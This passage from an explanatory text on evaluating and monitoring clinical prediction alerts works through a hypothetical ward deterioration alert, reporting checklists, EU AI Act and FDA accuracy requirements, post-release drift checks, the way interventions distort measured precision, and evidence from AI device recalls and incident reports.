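They also prefer AUC for comparing probes because different training methods put scores on different scales, so no single threshold would suit every probe. A researcher with enough negative examples can instead give each probe its own threshold, set to produce the same false positive rate. Bajwa and Poesio did this for probes that recognise high-stakes conversations. On test data similar to the training data, two of these probes had nearly equal AUCs, 0.962 and 0.968, but at a false positive rate of 1% the first caught 40% of the high-stakes cases and the second caught 68%.

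## Reporting the evidence and monitoring after release

A hospital may have tested an alert silently, counted its errors in each group and watched how staff respond to it, yet still decide whether to release it at a meeting where the AUC is the only number shown. To prevent this, the hospital can put the rest of the evidence in a short file that always accompanies the score.

### A file for one hospital alert

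In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants an alert system to find patients on ordinary wards who are about to become dangerously ill. It ran the system silently for 20 weeks on 10,000 admissions, and the patient deteriorated in 600 of them. The hospital wrote down the limits in the right-hand column before the run began. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Entry | Content | Limit set in advance |
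|---|---|---|
| Decision and users | A rapid response nurse visits within 30 minutes of the first alert in a stay | – |
| Label | Cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | – |
| Known fault of the label | Misses patients who deteriorate but stay on the ward because intensive care is full | – |
| Test population | All adults on the hospital's general wards for 20 weeks; 6% deteriorated | – |
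| Threshold | Predicted risk of 20%, because an unnecessary visit does a quarter as much harm as a necessary one does good | – |
| AUC | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | At least 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 60%, or 360 of 600 (56% to 64%) | At least 50% |
| Precision | 40%, or 360 of 900 alerts (37% to 43%) | At least 25% |
| Workload | About six alerts a day | At most ten |
| Calibration | Intercept 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14), slope 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) | Intercept within 0.2 of 0, slope within 0.2 of 1 |
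| Net benefit | 0.023, against 0.011 for the current warning score | Higher than the current score |
| Sensitivity by group | 25%, or 15 of 60 (16% to 37%), in patients on drugs that suppress the immune system; 57% to 68% in four other groups | At least 50% in every group |
| Evidence from use | In 210 of the 360 cases it caught, the alert came before staff called for help; no trial yet | At least half |
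| Switching off | More than 65 alerts in a week, an input missing for over 10% of patients, or a serious incident that the alert may have helped to cause | – |

The alert passes every test except the one for sensitivity by group. Drugs that suppress the immune system can hide a fever, so patients taking them may get low scores even shortly before they deteriorate. The upper end of the interval for their sensitivity is 37%, well below the 50% minimum, so chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain the failure. The AUC within this group is 0.88, so a list of AUCs by group would not have revealed the problem.

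Releasing the alert could harm patients in this group even though none of them has an alert now. Staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe, as some clinicians seemed to do when a system withheld its predictions. The release should therefore stop until the hospital has dealt with these patients. It could give them a lower threshold. If their scores follow bell curves, catching 60% of their cases would raise false alarms in the group from 9 to about 75 over 20 weeks, or about three more a week. The hospital would then need to check the threshold on new patients. In the meantime, it could release the alert for everyone else, as long as the screen clearly shows which patients the alert does not cover.

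### What guidelines and laws ask for

Much of this file overlaps with the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model using regression or machine learning. Under the checklist, researchers should explain how they chose any threshold, report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and state whether they corrected for class imbalance and recalibrated the risks afterwards. A paper that followed it could show the 25% sensitivity. But the checklist doesn't set a minimum performance, so a complete report can still describe a system that performs too poorly to use.

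The European Union's AI Act legally requires some reporting for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Providers must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Commission's *Annex 4* page lists what belongs in the technical documentation, including accuracy for particular groups of people and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system.

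"Accuracy" in the Act means how well a system does its job, rather than the share of cases it gets right. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that determine whether a system meets the Act's accuracy requirement: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what result to accept. Neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe a metric for a given use. In the paper's example, software that detects melanoma should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their check-up, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supports family doctors who already refer suspicious moles.

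These choices leave room for a weak justification. AUC combines results over many thresholds, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Act explicitly requires results to be broken down by group of people but not by metric. The maker of the ward alert could therefore declare an AUC of 0.90 overall and 0.88 for patients on immune-suppressing drugs, and add a paragraph on why AUC is a suitable metric. It could complete each heading this way without revealing that the alert misses three quarters of the cases in that group. Nobody yet knows whether the authorities would accept this. When the paper appeared in April 2026, there were no adopted standards, guidelines or court decisions on what level of accuracy is appropriate.

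European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, and once the EU has adopted it, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to describe procedures and leave the difficult judgements to providers, because acceptable error rates differ so much between uses. This variation is a good reason not to set one minimum sensitivity for every product, but a standard could still require every provider of an alarm to publish the alarm's sensitivity, precision and number of alerts at the recommended threshold, along with the base rate in the test.

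They also warn that putting a number on the relative harm of two errors is ethically controversial, because it implies that a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency. The ward alert's file includes such a number in the reason for its threshold. Any threshold implies such a number, and writing it down at least lets a patient or doctor object.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because technical standards and national authorities were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later note for businesses, gives the same dates and says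 they are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption lets hospitals keep tools they rely on, but it gives manufacturers a reason not to update an old model when monitoring shows that it needs an update.

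The final duties for medical devices are also uncertain. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the Act does, and it may then limit the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The European Union dropped a plan for a compulsory template for monitoring after release, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

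*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which doesn't require prospective testing on people. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a January 2025 draft recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and by subgroup, and describe how they will monitor the device in use. Separate guidance allows a manufacturer to agree with the FDA in advance on future updates and the tests each update must pass. A hospital still has to set its own limits for precision and workload, because both depend on its patients and staff.

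### Checking inputs, scores and alerts

Suppose the hospital solves the problem and releases the alert, and the alert's overall figures stay the same as in the silent run. Some faults will show up within hours, while others will take months to detect because the hospital has to wait for patients' outcomes.

The quickest check is to compare the inputs with those in the silent run. The hospital can do this daily for each input's typical value and share of missing values. If the laboratory starts to report lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, every value becomes about nine times as large, and the system may classify healthy patients as critically ill. A new policy under which fewer patients get blood tests is harder to notice, because the recorded values remain correct.

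The next check is on the scores. Banks often use the population stability index to see whether credit scores have shifted. If $e_i$ is the share of patients in score band $i$ during the silent run and $a_i$ is the share now, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose that 70% of patients used to have low scores, 21% had medium scores and 9% scored above the alert threshold, and that the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The share of patients above the threshold has risen by two thirds, but the population stability index is only 0.05, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. Like AUC, the index summarises the whole range of scores, so it can stay low despite a change that matters at the threshold.

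The hospital should therefore count alerts separately. It expects about 45 a week, and random variation will usually leave the count between 25 and 65. If 15% of the 500 weekly patients were above the threshold, there would be 75 alerts. A software fault or the start of the flu season could cause such a rise, and the input checks may help to tell them apart.

Calibration takes longer to check. Over 13 weeks, the system should predict about 390 deteriorations, and the standard deviation of the actual number is at most about 20. If 10% more patients deteriorate than predicted, the excess of 39 will stand out. In a single week, the excess would be only three patients, which is less than the ordinary variation.

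Errors in small groups take the longest to detect. Only about three patients a week deteriorate while taking immune-suppressing drugs, so after 13 weeks the margin of error for the alert's sensitivity in this group would still be about 15 percentage points. A doctor can read the record of every case the alert misses in this group and look for a common cause, rather than wait a year for a better estimate.

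Incident reporting does not require a minimum sample size. One nurse's report that an alert appeared on the wrong patient's chart is enough to show that something is broken. Staff need a quick way to report such problems, as well as unanswered alerts, and someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch the system off.

### When a successful alert appears to fail

Checks that rely on outcomes have a more basic problem, because alerts are meant to change those outcomes. If 40 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents half of these cases, only 20 deteriorate. Measured precision then falls from 40% to 20%, even though the system flagged the same patients. It would fall to zero if treatment prevented every case.

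The AUCs are calculated on the assumption that scores follow bell curves and that treatment works equally well for all flagged patients. Over another 20 weeks with the same kinds of patients, the hospital would see the following.

| | Silent run | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 900 | 900 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 360 | 180 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 240 | 240 |
| Measured precision | 40% | 20% |
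| Measured sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Measured AUC | 0.90 | about 0.85 |

The alert has prevented 180 patients from deteriorating, but all three measures of its performance are worse. The drop in total deteriorations from 600 to 420 is a clue to what happened, since the total would have stayed near 600 if the system had simply become less accurate. It is only a clue because the total also changes with the season and the mix of patients. Steady precision can also be a bad sign, because if 40% of flagged patients still deteriorated after release, the nurses' visits might be achieving nothing.

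The response to an alert can also raise measured precision, because the label here includes unplanned transfers to intensive care. If nurses transfer ten of every 100 flagged patients as a precaution, and those patients would have stayed stable anyway, the hospital will record ten more correct alerts and measured precision will be 30% instead of 20%.

Retraining the system on these outcomes could undo its benefit. The new data would contain many patients with alarming test results who did not deteriorate because a nurse treated them in time. A model trained on this data may associate these results with low risk and stop flagging the patients who most need a visit.

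The most reliable remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. If the hospital withheld 10% of its alerts, it would have 90 such patients in 20 weeks and could measure the true precision to within about 10 percentage points. But 36 of them would deteriorate, and the alert would have prevented half of those cases, so 18 patients would become seriously ill because of the measurement. Withholding 2% of alerts would harm about four patients, but the margin of error would be 23 percentage points, too wide to be of much use.

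Withholding alerts is hard to justify unless their benefit is still in doubt, and even then an ethics committee should approve the plan and set a date to stop. The hospital could withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where patients have the least to gain, but the results would apply only to similar patients.

Another design compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold, without withholding any alerts. A patient with a predicted risk of 19% gets no alert, while a nearly identical patient with a risk of 21% gets one. If 19% of the patients just below the threshold deteriorate but only 11% of those just above it do, the alert probably caused the difference. This design requires many patients close to the threshold, and it can't show how much the alert helps those at very high risk.

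The hospital can also model the treatment. Suppose that, without treatment, 50 of 100 flagged patients are very ill and have a 60% risk of deteriorating, while the other 50 are milder cases with a 20% risk. Nurses treat 40 of the very ill patients and 10 of the milder ones.

| | Untreated patients | Of these, deteriorate | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 10 of 50 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
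| Milder | 40 of 50 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |

Among the 50 untreated patients, 14 deteriorate, or 28%. This underestimates the precision, because the nurses treated most of the very ill patients. Weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated patient on behalf of similar patients who were treated. One in five very ill patients went untreated, so each of those counts five times. The weighted total is 40 deteriorations among 100 patients, so the true precision is 40%.

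This method does not require withholding treatment from anyone, but it works only if the records contain whatever led the nurses to treat one patient and not another. If a nurse acts because a patient looks grey and frightened, and nobody writes that down, the estimate will be wrong. The method also fails if nurses treat every very ill patient, because there are then no similar untreated patients to compare them with. A mistaken estimate is an ethical problem too, because the hospital may keep a harmful alert or switch off a useful one.

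### Recalls and incident reports

Regulators' records cover far more patients than one hospital's can. In November 2024, Lee and colleagues checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. They linked 60 devices, or 6.3%, to 182 recalls. Each pairing of a device with a recall number counts as one recall, so a single problem that affects several products can appear several times. A recall can also mean that a product was corrected, for example with a software patch, rather than removed from use.

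Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within 12 months of clearance. This is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 97% of all the devices had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues describe 43% as roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through 510(k). The age of the devices may explain part of the difference, because AI devices tend to be new, and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had early recalls.

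Manufacturers blamed errors in diagnosis or measurement for 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from a prediction model. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports the case for testing before release, but it doesn't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test their products may differ in other ways.

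Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead to hasty launches. Large companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

Reports of individual incidents are even harder to interpret. In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the system's software would use machine learning. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly occurred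 when the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

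Integra is right that the reports can't establish the cause. The FDA warns that they may be incomplete, and they don't include the number of operations in which nothing went wrong. There were about three reports a year before the change and 25 a year after it. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be about the same. Publicity and lawsuits may also lead people to report problems they would once have ignored. But the reports can't rule out the software as the cause either, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

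To find out, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each software version, and a record of the instrument's position as the system reported it and its actual position. A hospital can collect similar data for its own alert. For each incident, it should save the software version, the inputs, the score, the threshold, when someone saw the alert, and what they did. It can then run the same inputs through the previous version to check whether the patient would have had an alert before the update.
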